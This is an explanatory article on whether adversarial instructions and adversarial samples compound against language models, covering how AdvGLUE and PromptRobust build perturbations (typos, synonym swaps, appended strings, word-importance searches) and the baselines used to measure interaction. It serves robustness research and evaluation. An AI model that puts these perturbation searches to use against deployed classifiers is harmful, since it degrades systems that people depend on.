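# Adversarial Prompts Combined with Adversarial Samples: Whether the Two Attacks Compound in Language Models

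## The instruction, the sample and the question of attacking both

When people use a large language model such as GPT-4 for a repeated task, the input usually has two parts: an instruction, which states the task, and a sample, which is the text to work on. A company sorting film reviews might write one instruction asking for "positive" or "negative" and then paste in the reviews one after another. Small changes to either part, such as a typo or an odd synonym, can make the model give wrong answers. Researchers have mostly studied these two weaknesses separately. It is much less clear how altering both parts at once affects accuracy, and whether the two attacks together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

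### The two parts of an input

In *PromptRobust*, a benchmark of altered instructions, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction, x is the sample, and the brackets mean only that one text follows the other. They call P the "prompt", and an "adversarial prompt" in this narrow sense is an altered P. Outside this literature, "prompt" often means the whole input. Some inputs have no x. A request for a story about a fox, for example, is all instruction, so the question of attacking both parts doesn't arise.

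If P′ is an altered instruction and x′ is an altered sample, there are four inputs to compare. The clean instruction below comes from PromptRobust. The sample and its altered form come from AdvGLUE, a set of altered test items that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) published in *Adversarial GLUE*.

| Version | Instruction | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, [P, x] | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': | In execution, this clever idea is far less funny than the original, killers from space. |
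| Instruction altered, [P′, x] | Evaluaet the sentimnet of the givn text and clasify it as 'positive' or 'negative': | In execution, this clever idea is far less funny than the original, killers from space. |
| Sample altered, [P, x′] | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': | In execution, this clever idea is far smaller funny than the original, killers from space. |
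| Both altered, [P′, x′] | Evaluaet the sentimnet of the givn text and clasify it as 'positive' or 'negative': | In execution, this clever idea is far smaller funny than the original, killers from space. |

The right answer is "negative" in every row. Replacing "less" with "smaller" flipped the answer to "positive" in BERT and RoBERTa, the older language models that Wang and colleagues used to build their test set. The misspellings in P′ are only an illustration. No algorithm searched for them, and they may well not hurt a good model's accuracy.

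### What makes an alteration adversarial

That last point matters, because a random typo is not yet an attack. An adversarial alteration is one that somebody has looked for because it causes errors, within limits that keep the meaning intact. For a single sample x with correct label y, Zhu and colleagues define the search as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x+\delta);\, y]$$

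Here f_θ is the model, δ is the change to the text, and ℒ is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The set 𝒞 contains the permitted changes, such as swaps between words of similar meaning. Without this restriction, an attacker could replace a bad review with a good one and claim to have fooled the model. A change counts as adversarial only if a human reader would still answer y.

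An adversarial prompt may not come from an attacker. Zhu and colleagues use the term both for an instruction that an attacker has tampered with and for one that a careless user has mistyped. They describe their purpose as simulating the user, so the attack algorithms serve as a way to generate plausible mistakes. They assert that people make mistakes of this kind but do not measure how often. A search that keeps the most damaging typo it can find also represents ordinary typing poorly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation more openly, describing their samples as approximating the worst case.

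The task stays the same in all four rows of the table, unlike in prompt injection, where someone plants text that gives the model a different task. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) also distinguishes AdvGLUE and PromptRobust, which change surface wording, from injections, which change the model's objective.

### One instruction, many samples

The two attacks differ in reach. An altered review can mislead the model about that review and no other. An altered instruction goes in front of every review in the pile. With P′ standing for P + δ, the objective that Zhu and colleagues give for attacking an instruction shows the difference:

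$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta([P', x_i]);\, y_i\big)$$

There is still only one δ, but the sum now runs over a dataset of N samples, each with its own label. In their sentiment test, each altered instruction preceded 872 review sentences (200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, to reduce cost). They therefore say that an altered prompt "arguably" has a larger impact than an altered sample.

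An altered instruction reaches every sample it is used with, but it does not necessarily reduce accuracy more than altered samples do. Its effects across samples can add up to a large total while the model still gets most of them right, and an attacker who tailors a change to each sample could easily do more damage overall.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings that would cause errors when placed in front of any input. The string "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Turning negative reviews positive took a different string, "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%. These models had no instruction to attack, and the string sat next to the sample, but the same text was still reused across many inputs,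 as an adversarial instruction would be. Such gibberish is easy to catch with simple checks, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out, while a misspelled instruction looks like something a person would type.

Attacking both parts means pairing one P′ with a separate x′ for each item. In a combined attack, the attacker searches for P′ and x′ independently. An attacker could also search for both together against the same model, which is called a joint attack and is a harder test.

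### The five tasks and what guessing would score

The five tasks in AdvGLUE recur throughout the research on this question. They all come from GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). For each of the five, the model picks a label from a short list.

| Task | What the model decides | Labels | Random guessing | Always the commonest label | People, on unaltered text |
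|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 2 | 50% | 51% | 97.8% |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do these two questions mean the same? | 2 | 50% | 59% | 80.4% |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first text entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 33% | 38% | 92.0% |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 2 | 50% | 50% | 91.2% |
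| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first text entail the second? | 2 | 50% | 57% | 93.6% |

The fifth column comes from the label counts in AdvGLUE's public development set. In QQP, for instance, 46 of the 78 pairs are "not equivalent", so a program that always gave that answer would score 59%. On the hidden test set, it would score 70% (297 of 422). A QQP score in the sixties may therefore mean very little, while the same score on MNLI is well above what guessing would achieve.

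The human figures come from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave non-expert crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice items per task, then took the majority vote of five. The workers scored low on QQP, while BERT, trained on hundreds of thousands of QQP pairs, reached 89.3%, well above the human figure. Nangia and Bowman report that they struggled to write concise instructions that matched the official QQP labels. A language model given only an instruction is in much the same position as those workers, so some of its QQP errors probably come from what even a perfectly clean P leaves out.

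Models can score below random guessing. BERT did so on all five AdvGLUE tasks, scoring 33.0% on the benchmark's version of SST-2, which is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues selected many of the samples because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. Chat-style models can also score below chance because they write free text, and any reply that isn't one of the permitted labels counts as wrong. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Dolly-6B scored 0.53% on ordinary QQP with no attack. A model could hardly be wrong that consistently on a two-way choice unless it knew the right answers and reversed them, so Dolly-6B more likely almost never produced a usable label. Any near-zero score under attack may have the same cause, unless someone has checked the replies and ruled it out.

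### Test samples, training data and worked examples

In machine learning, an "example" can be an item that a model learns from or one that it is tested on. The adversarial examples in AdvGLUE are all test items, and GLUE's training data is unchanged. For SST-2, a model would train on the usual 67,349 sentences and then be tested on 1,420 adversarial ones. Because the model does not train on the altered sentences, a low score reflects how it handles them after training.

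*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between manipulating a model's training data and supplying adversarial inputs to degrade its performance. Attacks on P and x both belong to the second category. The model's parameters are the same in all four rows of the first table.

There is something in between, though. Users often put a few solved cases into the input to show the model what they want. Zhu and colleagues write this as [P, E, x], where E is a set of worked examples, each a sample together with its answer:

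$$E = \{[x_1, y_1],\,[x_2, y_2],\,[x_3, y_3]\}$$

In the experiments, E consisted of three worked examples drawn at random from a task's training set. One example for SST-2 is the phrase "contains no wit, only labored gags", with the answer "negative". If an attacker altered the wording or answer of such an example, the model would process x with a faulty example in its input. This is the closest equivalent, at the time of use, to an adversarial training example, but the resemblance is loose because the altered example changes no parameters and disappears with the input. The same worked examples normally accompany every x, so an altered E is more like an altered instruction than an altered sample in how many inputs it can affect.

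### What could happen, and why it matters

Suppose a model gets 90% of clean inputs right. Altering only the instruction lowers its accuracy to 80%, and altering only the samples lowers it to 70%. If the losses of 10 and 20 points add up, accuracy under the combined attack should be 60%.

It might leave 45%, in which case the attacks compound: together they do more damage than the separate results predicted. It might leave 60%, as expected. It might leave 68%, perhaps because the bad instruction mostly spoils answers that the bad samples had already spoiled. Or it might leave 75%, better than the altered samples managed with a clean instruction, so that the second attack has repaired some of the harm of the first. This last outcome sounds perverse, but Zhu and colleagues saw it happen. When they tried both attacks on GPT-4, accuracy usually fell further and occasionally rose, and they left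 the rises for future research. (The figure of 60% rests on the assumption that losses add. Other baselines are defensible and can change the verdict.)

Which of these is typical matters because people often test the two attacks separately. AdvGLUE alters samples. PromptRobust alters instructions and, apart from that one experiment, pairs them with clean samples. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists resistance to manipulated inputs and sensitivity to rephrased prompts as separate dimensions, though it notes that such categories often overlap and interact. If the losses add, a developer can calculate the combined loss from the two separate results. If they compound, the combined loss can be severe even when both separate results look reassuring. If they overlap, adding them overstates the combined loss.

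Real inputs can contain faults in both the instruction and the sample. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of Prompting* that typos and small errors in character order can significantly impair language models, and someone typing in a hurry will make those errors in both the question and the text they are asking about. In a deployed product, the two faults can also come from different people, because the developer writes the instruction P once, perhaps clumsily, and strangers supply the sample x. A spammer who tunes a message to get past a filter never sees the filter's instruction and doesn't need to. If that instruction is fragile, the model receives a weak prompt and an adversarial sample together, although nobody planned the combination.

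## How adversarial samples and adversarial prompts are made

To test a combined attack on GPT-4, Zhu and colleagues took samples from AdvGLUE and instructions from PromptRobust. Different teams built these collections two years apart. They used many of the same tools but attacked different models and set different limits on how much of a text an attack could change.

### Fourteen ways to alter a sample

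Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from ordinary GLUE items with known correct labels. They took every item in the development sets of SST-2 (872 sentences) and RTE (277 pairs) and sampled 1,000 cases from those of the larger tasks. They altered these items with ten automatic methods and added four collections of handwritten test items, for a total of 14 "attack methods". CheckList and StressTest appear twice because each supplies both an automatic method and a set of handwritten items.

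| Level | Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | TextBugger | Misspells important words | "huge" → "hu ge" |
| Word | TextFooler | Swaps important words for close neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings | "chest" → "torso" |
| Word | BERT-ATTACK | Swaps in words that BERT predicts would fit the gap | "coat" → "sleeve" |
| Word | SememePSO | Swaps in words with shared units of meaning in the HowNet dictionary | "influenced" → "infected" |
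| Word | CompAttack | Combines the word changes above | "bubble" → "bybble" |
| Sentence | SCPN | Paraphrases to fit a grammatical template | The whole sentence changes |
| Sentence | T3 | Alters a numerical encoding of the sentence's syntax tree | "has" → "had" |
| Sentence | AdvFever | Applies 23 rewriting rules | The sentence now opens with "There exists" |
| Sentence | StressTest (automatic) | Appends an empty truth | "and true is true" |
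| Sentence | CheckList (automatic) | Inserts random links and user handles | A link after the question |
| Handwritten | CheckList | Tests negation and the order of events | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." |
| Handwritten | StressTest | Tests reasoning about numbers | Does "in 3 hours" entail "in less than 6 hours"? |
| Handwritten | ANLI | Crowd workers write items that defeat a current model | Does a model who appeared on the cover of Vogue Italia live in Italy? |
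| Handwritten | AdvSQuAD | Offers a sentence that looks like an answer | The date of the "Champ Bowl", for a question about the Super Bowl |

All five word-level methods need a model to attack, because they search by trying changes and checking how the model's answer is affected. Wang and colleagues used three stand-ins, or surrogate models, trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models that answer jointly. TextBugger and TextFooler first rank the words in a sample by how much they affect the surrogate's answer, then change the important ones.

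CompAttack instead uses the surrogate's internals. It looks for a change e\* to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(e^*) = \lVert e^* \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x')$$

The first term measures the size of the change. The function g decreases as the altered sample x′ gets closer to causing the desired error, and c sets how much weight the error gets relative to the size of the change. The result then has to stay close to real typos, dictionary synonyms or words that fit the context, because an arbitrary change to the numbers that represent the text wouldn't correspond to any actual text.

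Before filtering, TextFooler flipped about 95% of the answers that the surrogate models had got right on SST-2, while AdvFever's rewriting rules flipped 0.6%. A high success rate may just mean that the method changed what the review says, so Wang and colleagues put the output through several filters.

### The filters

Wang and colleagues kept an altered sample only if it fooled all three surrogates. Word-level alterations also had to leave at least 85% of the words unchanged. Counting changed words makes little sense for sentence-level attacks, so for those they kept the alterations with the highest BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning.

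Wang and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the remaining samples. They had the workers practise on 20 ordinary GLUE items and admitted only those who got at least 85% right. Out of 100 workers per task, 70 qualified for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI. Five qualified workers labelled each altered sample, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

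This test is fairly strict, but it let some mistakes through. One published QQP example began with the questions "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", correctly labelled as not equivalent. The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" and the benchmark kept the old label. The surrogates' new answer, "equivalent", looks right, so a model that reads the pair correctly would be marked wrong.

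Wang and colleagues also report a human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the filtered samples, depending on the task. They picked one of the five workers at random and checked that worker's label against the majority. But the filter kept only samples on which at least four of the five workers agreed, so a random worker would match the majority about 80% of the time or more, and the figure doesn't measure how well a new reader would do.

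Agreement between workers is more informative. Fleiss' kappa measures it on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For QNLI, kappa rose from 0.11 before filtering to 0.44 after. Qualified workers reached 0.68 on ordinary QNLI items, so some of the adversarial ones probably confuse people as well as models.

### What the 90% figure means

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support the wording of their abstract, which says that around 90% of the examples from most attack algorithms either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. The breakdown covers the five word-level methods and shows what happened to the altered samples that had fooled their first target.

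| Task | Didn't fool all three surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed on a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |

Automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the samples, mostly because the alteration failed to fool a second or third model, which doesn't show whether the meaning changed. Changing too many words is a better hint that it did, but no person checked the samples removed for that reason. Annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of the total, and 5% to 10% survived.

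Between 53% and 71% of the samples that reached annotators still failed. These figures may slightly overstate how often the attacks fail in general. An alteration that really turns a good review into a bad one will appear to fool every model, so requiring samples to fool all three surrogates favours alterations that people should reject.

Annotators accepted typos much more often than synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger samples they saw, which use typos, and 63% of the TextFooler samples, which use synonyms. People can easily read "hu ge" as "huge", but a wrong synonym changes the meaning. PromptRobust uses both methods on instructions, so the same difference may appear there.

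### The finished set

More than a third of AdvGLUE's hidden test set (1,760 of 4,978 items) never went through this process. Wang and colleagues skipped the filters for the automatic distractions and the handwritten items because they considered these valid by definition or because crowd workers had already checked them. The unfiltered items are also among the hardest. DeBERTa, which had the best average score of the models they tested, got 75% of the typo items right but 47% of the distraction items and only 23% of the ANLI items. A low AdvGLUE score therefore reflects difficult reasoning as well as altered wording, and many of the handwritten items have no clean original to compare with.

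The public part of the benchmark is small.

| Task | Development set (public) | Test set (hidden) | Value of one answer in the development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 1,420 | 0.7 points |
| QQP | 78 | 422 | 1.3 points |
| MNLI | 283 | 1,864 | 0.4 points |
| QNLI | 148 | 968 | 0.7 points |
| RTE | 81 | 304 | 1.2 points |
| Total | 738 | 4,978 | |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE* lists six development sets because it divides MNLI into a "matched" part, drawn from the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" part, drawn from other kinds. Researchers must upload the model itself to get a score on the hidden test set. Outsiders can't do that with GPT-4, so in practice they are limited to the 738 public items.

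Those items aren't fully independent of each other either. Wang and colleagues split the original GLUE items nine to one and published the altered versions of the smaller share. A tenth of RTE's 277 pairs is about 28, but its development set has 81 altered pairs, none of them handwritten. If the split went as described, each original pair appears in about three altered forms on average. A model that misunderstands one form will probably misunderstand the others, so the set holds less information than 81 separate pairs would.

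### Searching for a harmful instruction

The fullest account of how the instructions in PromptRobust came about is in its first version, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptBench*. The aim is still to find the one permitted change to the instruction P that does the most harm across a whole dataset. Nobody can try every permitted change, so the character-level and word-level attacks take a shortcut. They delete each word w from the instruction in turn and measure how much accuracy falls. In symbols, the importance of a word is

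$$I(w) = \text{Acc}(P) - \text{Acc}(P \setminus w)$$

where Acc(P) is the model's accuracy over the dataset with instruction P, and P∖w is the instruction without that word. The search then starts with the most important word, tries the available replacements, keeps the most harmful, and moves on to the next word. It stops when it has reached a preset goal or has no replacements left.

In an example with invented numbers, the instruction "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'" scores 90%. Deleting "given" changes nothing, deleting "sentiment" lowers the score to 84%, and deleting "classify" lowers it to 81%. The search starts with "classify" because deleting it lowers the score most. One misspelling of the word gives a score of 89% and another gives 78%, so the search keeps the second. It then moves on to "sentiment", with "classify" still misspelled.

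This method needs only the model's answers, so in principle it works on commercial models, but it takes many queries. Zhu and colleagues report that finding one altered instruction took about 100 passes over the dataset on average, which means 100,000 queries for 1,000 samples, or 20,000 for the 200 samples they used with ChatGPT. They never ran the search against GPT-4, and instead gave it the instructions they had found by attacking ChatGPT.

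A word-by-word search can easily miss the worst instruction, because two changes that are harmless alone might be harmful together. This biases the measured damage downward. Zhu and colleagues also define the search and the reported score on the same dataset, which inflates the measured damage because the search picks alterations that happen to do badly on those particular samples. The worst of 50 random strings will look at least slightly harmful on 200 samples, even if none of them has any real effect.

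For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions that state the task and ten that give the model a role, such as "sentiment analysis tool". They tried each instruction with and without three worked examples, which made four types, and attacked the three best performers of each type. Applying seven attacks to each of these 12 instructions produced 84 altered instructions per model and dataset.

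### Seven attacks at four levels

Five of the seven attacks also appear in AdvGLUE. The table shows how each attack changed a mathematics instruction that originally began "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives the share of the clean score that models lost, averaged over models and datasets.

| Level | Attack | Method | Altered instruction | Average loss |
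|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Typos | As a mathematics instructorr, calculate the answers to … | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Typos | As a mathematics iestructor, calculate the answex to … | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | Synonyms | As a mathematics prof, calculate the address to … | 31% |
| Word | BertAttack | Words that fit the context | As a mathematics instructor, calculate the sum to … | 33% |
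| Sentence | CheckList | A random string at the end | … the following problem related to KjPJJ2a7RB | 12% |
| Sentence | StressTest | An empty truth at the end | … the following problem related to and false is not true | 11% |
| Semantic | Semantic | Instructions translated from other languages | Compute the result of … | 22% |

The sentence-level and semantic attacks don't rank words. For CheckList, Zhu and colleagues generated 50 random ten-character strings, tried each at the end of the instruction, and kept the most harmful. StressTest had three candidates: "and true is true", "and false is not true", and the first of these repeated five times. The semantic attack is meant to imitate how speakers of other languages might phrase a request. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of an English instruction in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean), and Google Translate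 turned them back into English. The result is a new instruction rather than an altered one, so this attack measures how much a model depends on phrasing.

The two word-level attacks did the most damage, but they also changed the meaning of the instruction. "Calculate the address" isn't a request anyone would make about a mathematics problem, and "calculate the sum" is the wrong request if the problem is a subtraction. Some of the 31% and 33% may come from models that roughly followed the altered instruction.

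Zhu and colleagues didn't let the search change certain words, such as the labels "positive" and "negative" in sentiment tasks and the word "translation" in translation tasks. Otherwise, an attack could change "negative" to "bad", and if the model then answered "bad", the scoring would count a sensible answer as an error. They also left the worked examples unaltered.

Other limits kept the new instruction close to the old one. For TextBugger, TextFooler and BertAttack, the two instructions had to score at least 0.8 or 0.84 for similarity, depending on the attack, as measured by a separate language model. DeepWordBug could make up to 30 single-character edits, a loose limit for the sentiment instruction above, which has only about 85 characters. TextFooler's limit on replacement words was also looser than in AdvGLUE. A replacement word in an instruction needed a similarity score of at least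 0.6 with the original word, compared with 0.7 in AdvGLUE (0.8 in its sentiment tasks).

### Whether the altered instructions keep their meaning

To test whether people would still accept these instructions, Zhu and colleagues showed five evaluators 100 randomly chosen altered instructions, each next to its original, and asked whether the two meant the same. They left out the sentence-level attacks because those only add text at the end. For the other attacks, they report that the evaluators judged at least 85% acceptable, but the 85% line in their chart is an average over evaluators and attacks, so the rate for a single attack could be lower.

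The evaluators rejected "read the standard excerpt and pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful", an altered version of "Read the provided excerpt and choose between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its sentiment". They accepted a grammar instruction to "analyze the Tgiven sentence and deciRe if it is grammXatically correct". More surprisingly, they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer", which originally asked the model to resolve a mathematical question.

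These results look much better than AdvGLUE's, where annotators threw out more than half of the word-level alterations they saw. The attacks on instructions may have been gentler in some respects, and AdvGLUE's annotators saw only alterations that had fooled three models. The tests also differed. AdvGLUE's annotators had to label the altered text, and a sample failed if they couldn't agree on the right answer. PromptRobust's evaluators could see the original instruction, which makes it much easier to work out what a garbled version meant. A closer equivalent to AdvGLUE's test would be to give people only the altered instruction and check whether they do the right task.

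The benchmark's main results include the instructions that the evaluators rejected, but Zhu and colleagues also published a second set of figures without them. In the second set, the average loss from BertAttack is slightly lower, at 31% instead of 33%. However, the loss from CheckList is 16% instead of 12%, although the evaluators never judged a CheckList instruction. Something else must have changed between the two sets, so the comparison is weak evidence that the rejected instructions don't matter.

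### The two procedures side by side

| | AdvGLUE | PromptRobust |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The sample | The instruction |
| Target model | BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble | The model under test, except that GPT-4 received instructions found by attacking ChatGPT |
| What the search tries to achieve | A wrong answer on one sample | The greatest loss of accuracy over a whole dataset |
| What stays clean | There is no instruction to alter | All samples and worked examples |
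| Main limit on changes | At most 15% of words, for word-level attacks | Similarity scores or a maximum number of edits, plus protected words |
| Human check | Five workers labelled every sample that passed the automatic filters | Five evaluators compared 100 altered instructions with their originals |
| If the check failed | The sample was out | The instruction stayed in the main results |

The rejected sentiment instruction has three new words out of 14, or 21%, and the accepted grammar instruction has typos in five words out of 22, or 23%. Both would have failed AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words before any person saw them.

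BERT and RoBERTa had no instruction because training on SST-2 had already made each of them a classifier that labels the sentiment of a sentence. The altered samples therefore mislead models already trained for the task. That doesn't show whether they also mislead a model that has to read its task from an instruction.

Wang and colleagues do have some evidence that their samples work on models other than the surrogates. ELECTRA, which they hadn't attacked, averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE, even lower than RoBERTa's 50.2%. But ELECTRA had also trained on each GLUE task, like the surrogates. They left large models that generate text from a few worked examples, the kind to which GPT-4 belongs, for future work. (A later set, AdvGLUE++, attacks newer models.)

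Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on adversarial samples combined with adversarial prompts, neither of which was made for GPT-4. The samples had fooled BERT-like models that saw no instruction, and the prompts had lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on clean samples.

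## How to tell whether two attacks compound

A full test of a combined attack needs four accuracy measurements, one for each pairing of a clean or adversarial instruction with clean or adversarial samples. In the symbols below, the first digit refers to the instruction and the second to the samples, and 1 means adversarial.

| | Clean samples | Adversarial samples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction | A₀₀ | A₀₁ |
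| Adversarial instruction | A₁₀ | A₁₁ |

Medical researchers use the same layout when they give some patients one drug, some another, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) labels the four response rates the same way, from p₀₀ to p₁₁.

Suppose accuracy is 50% on adversarial samples and drops to 35% when the instruction is adversarial too. The second attack still does harm, but the two attacks may not compound, because the same instruction might also lower accuracy on clean samples by 15 points or more. We can only tell by measuring A₁₀, the accuracy on clean samples with the adversarial instruction, which Zhu and colleagues omit from their table of GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE.

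### Two baselines that can disagree

A baseline is the value that A₁₁ would have if the two attacks didn't interact. The additive baseline assumes that the losses in percentage points add up:

$$A_{11}^{\text{add}} = A_{10} + A_{01} - A_{00}$$

The multiplicative baseline assumes that an adversarial instruction preserves the same share of the correct answers whether the samples are clean or adversarial:

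$$A_{11}^{\text{mult}} = \frac{A_{10} \times A_{01}}{A_{00}}$$

The additive and multiplicative baselines can disagree, as they do when A₀₀ = 80%, A₁₀ = 60%, A₀₁ = 50% and A₁₁ = 35%. The adversarial instruction alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and the adversarial samples alone lower it by 30, so the additive baseline is 30%. The model scores 5 points above that, so by this measure the attacks under-compound. But the instruction preserves 75% (60/80) of the correct answers on clean samples, so the multiplicative baseline is 75% of 50%, or 37.5%. The model scores 2.5 points below that, so by this measure the attacks over-compound.

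Both calculations are correct. Statisticians have long known about this problem, and *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. Walter and Belo point out that if both attacks have some effect, a result that shows no interaction on one scale must show one on another.

When both attacks lower accuracy, the multiplicative baseline is always the higher of the two, by

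$$\frac{(A_{00}-A_{10})(A_{00}-A_{01})}{A_{00}}$$

The two predictions differ by 7.5 points in the example. If the attacks had lowered accuracy by only 5 and 10 points, the difference would be about 0.6. The choice of baseline therefore matters most when both attacks are strong, and only if A₁₁ falls between the two predictions.

A third choice is the log-odds scale. The odds of a correct answer are A/(1 − A), so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. Adding the attacks' effects on the log-odds is the same as multiplying their odds ratios, which gives predicted odds of 1.5 × 1 / 4 = 0.375, or an accuracy of about 27%. On this scale the attacks again under-compound. Counting errors instead of correct answers leads to the same conclusion. The multiplicative baseline lacks this advantage, since applying it to the error rates of 20%, 40% and 50% gives a predicted error rate of 100%.

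An interaction in accuracy may not reflect an interaction in the model's underlying grasp of the task. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a memory experiment in which waiting longer lowers recall by 0.30 in people who learned a word list poorly and by 0.16 in people who learned it well. This interaction in recall can arise even if the effects of waiting and learning simply add up on an underlying scale of memory strength, provided that recall isn't a linear function of strength. A model's accuracy could easily have a similar nonlinear relationship to its grasp of the task. A claim that two attacks compound should therefore be limited to accuracy unless there is independent reason to think they also compound in their effect on that grasp.

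The additive baseline is the natural one for a developer who wants to know how many extra reviews the model will get wrong. *Annual Research Review* describes general agreement that additive effects suit public health questions with yes-or-no outcomes, for much the same reason. It favors the multiplicative model for studying mechanisms that act in stages.

### What the averages hide

The additive baseline can also be interpreted item by item. Here are two ways 100 items could produce the four accuracies in the example.

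| What happens to the item | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four cells | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong in all four cells | 20 | 20 |
| Only the instruction attack breaks it | 15 | 10 |
| Only the sample attack breaks it | 25 | 20 |
| Either attack alone breaks it | 5 | 10 |
| Only the two attacks together break it | 0 | 5 |

Items in the third and fourth rows also stay wrong under the combined attack. In Case 1, the combined attack breaks exactly the items that at least one of the attacks breaks alone. In Case 2, five items stay correct under each attack alone but fail under the combined attack, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that two attacks compound. The averages are the same in both cases because a larger overlap elsewhere offsets these five items.

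If neither attack alone turns any wrong answers right, a result below the additive baseline proves that some items fail only under the combination, because the two attacks couldn't break that many items separately even if they never broke the same one. A result below the multiplicative baseline doesn't prove this, since Case 1 is below that baseline and has no such items.

### The performance drop rate

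Zhu and colleagues summarise the harm of an adversarial instruction as a performance drop rate (PDR), the share of the original score that the model loses:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the adversarial instruction}}{\text{score with the clean instruction}}$$

The rate is meant for comparing tasks with different scoring systems and starting scores, where a loss in points isn't very useful. A negative rate means the score went up.

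The instruction attack's rate is 1 − A₁₀/A₀₀ on clean samples and 1 − A₁₁/A₀₁ on adversarial samples. In the example these rates are 25% and 30%, so the attack looks stronger on adversarial samples, even though it lowers accuracy by 15 points on them and by 20 points on clean ones. Comparing the two rates is equivalent to using the multiplicative baseline, because the second rate is larger exactly when A₁₁ is below A₁₀ × A₀₁ / A₀₀.

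A low starting score inflates the drop rate. Losing 6 points is a drop of 7.5% from a score of 80%, but 50% from a score of 12%. On MNLI, Zhu and colleagues report an average drop rate of 67% for Vicuna, an open chat model, and 13% for ChatGPT. But with clean instructions, Vicuna averaged only 12.9% on that task, far below chance, while ChatGPT averaged 76.7%. These figures imply losses of about 9 points for Vicuna and 10 for ChatGPT. The estimates are rough because the attacks targeted the best clean instructions, on which Vicuna presumably started higher, but the difference between the two models' losses in points must be much smaller than the rates suggest. Adversarial samples lower the starting score by design, so we should expect this inflation in a combined attack.

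The rate can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so its average can mislead. Suppose one altered instruction raises a score from 5% to 15% and another cuts a score from 80% to 20%. The rates are −200% and 75%, and their average is about −63%, which looks like a large improvement even though average accuracy fell from 42.5% to 17.5%. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna instructions that BertAttack had altered to harm Flan-T5-large. The average drop rate was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 points, and a similar effect may explain this strange result.

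### Floors at zero and at guessing

Accuracy can't go below zero, so compounding may be impossible to detect when each attack is strong. If A₀₀ is 80%, A₁₀ is 35% and A₀₁ is 30%, the additive baseline is −15%, so even a model that gets every item wrong will appear to under-compound.

Random guessing keeps accuracy above zero, which can hide compounding. Suppose a model's clean accuracy on a two-way task is 90% and each attack alone lowers it to 60%. The additive baseline is 30% and the multiplicative one is 40%. If the combination leaves the model guessing at random, it will still score about 50%, so the attacks will appear to under-compound against both baselines. One remedy is to apply the multiplicative baseline only to the part of each score above 50%. That part is 40 points on clean inputs and 10 points under each attack, so the prediction is 50 + 10 × 10 / 40 = 52.5%, and a score of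 50% now counts as slight over-compounding. This correction assumes that the model picks a permitted label.

More data doesn't remove the problem. *Robustness of statistical methods* reports simulations in which a floor shrank a real difference between two groups towards zero and also narrowed its confidence interval, so the results looked like strong evidence of no difference. It's better to weaken the attacks until all four accuracies are well above the floor.

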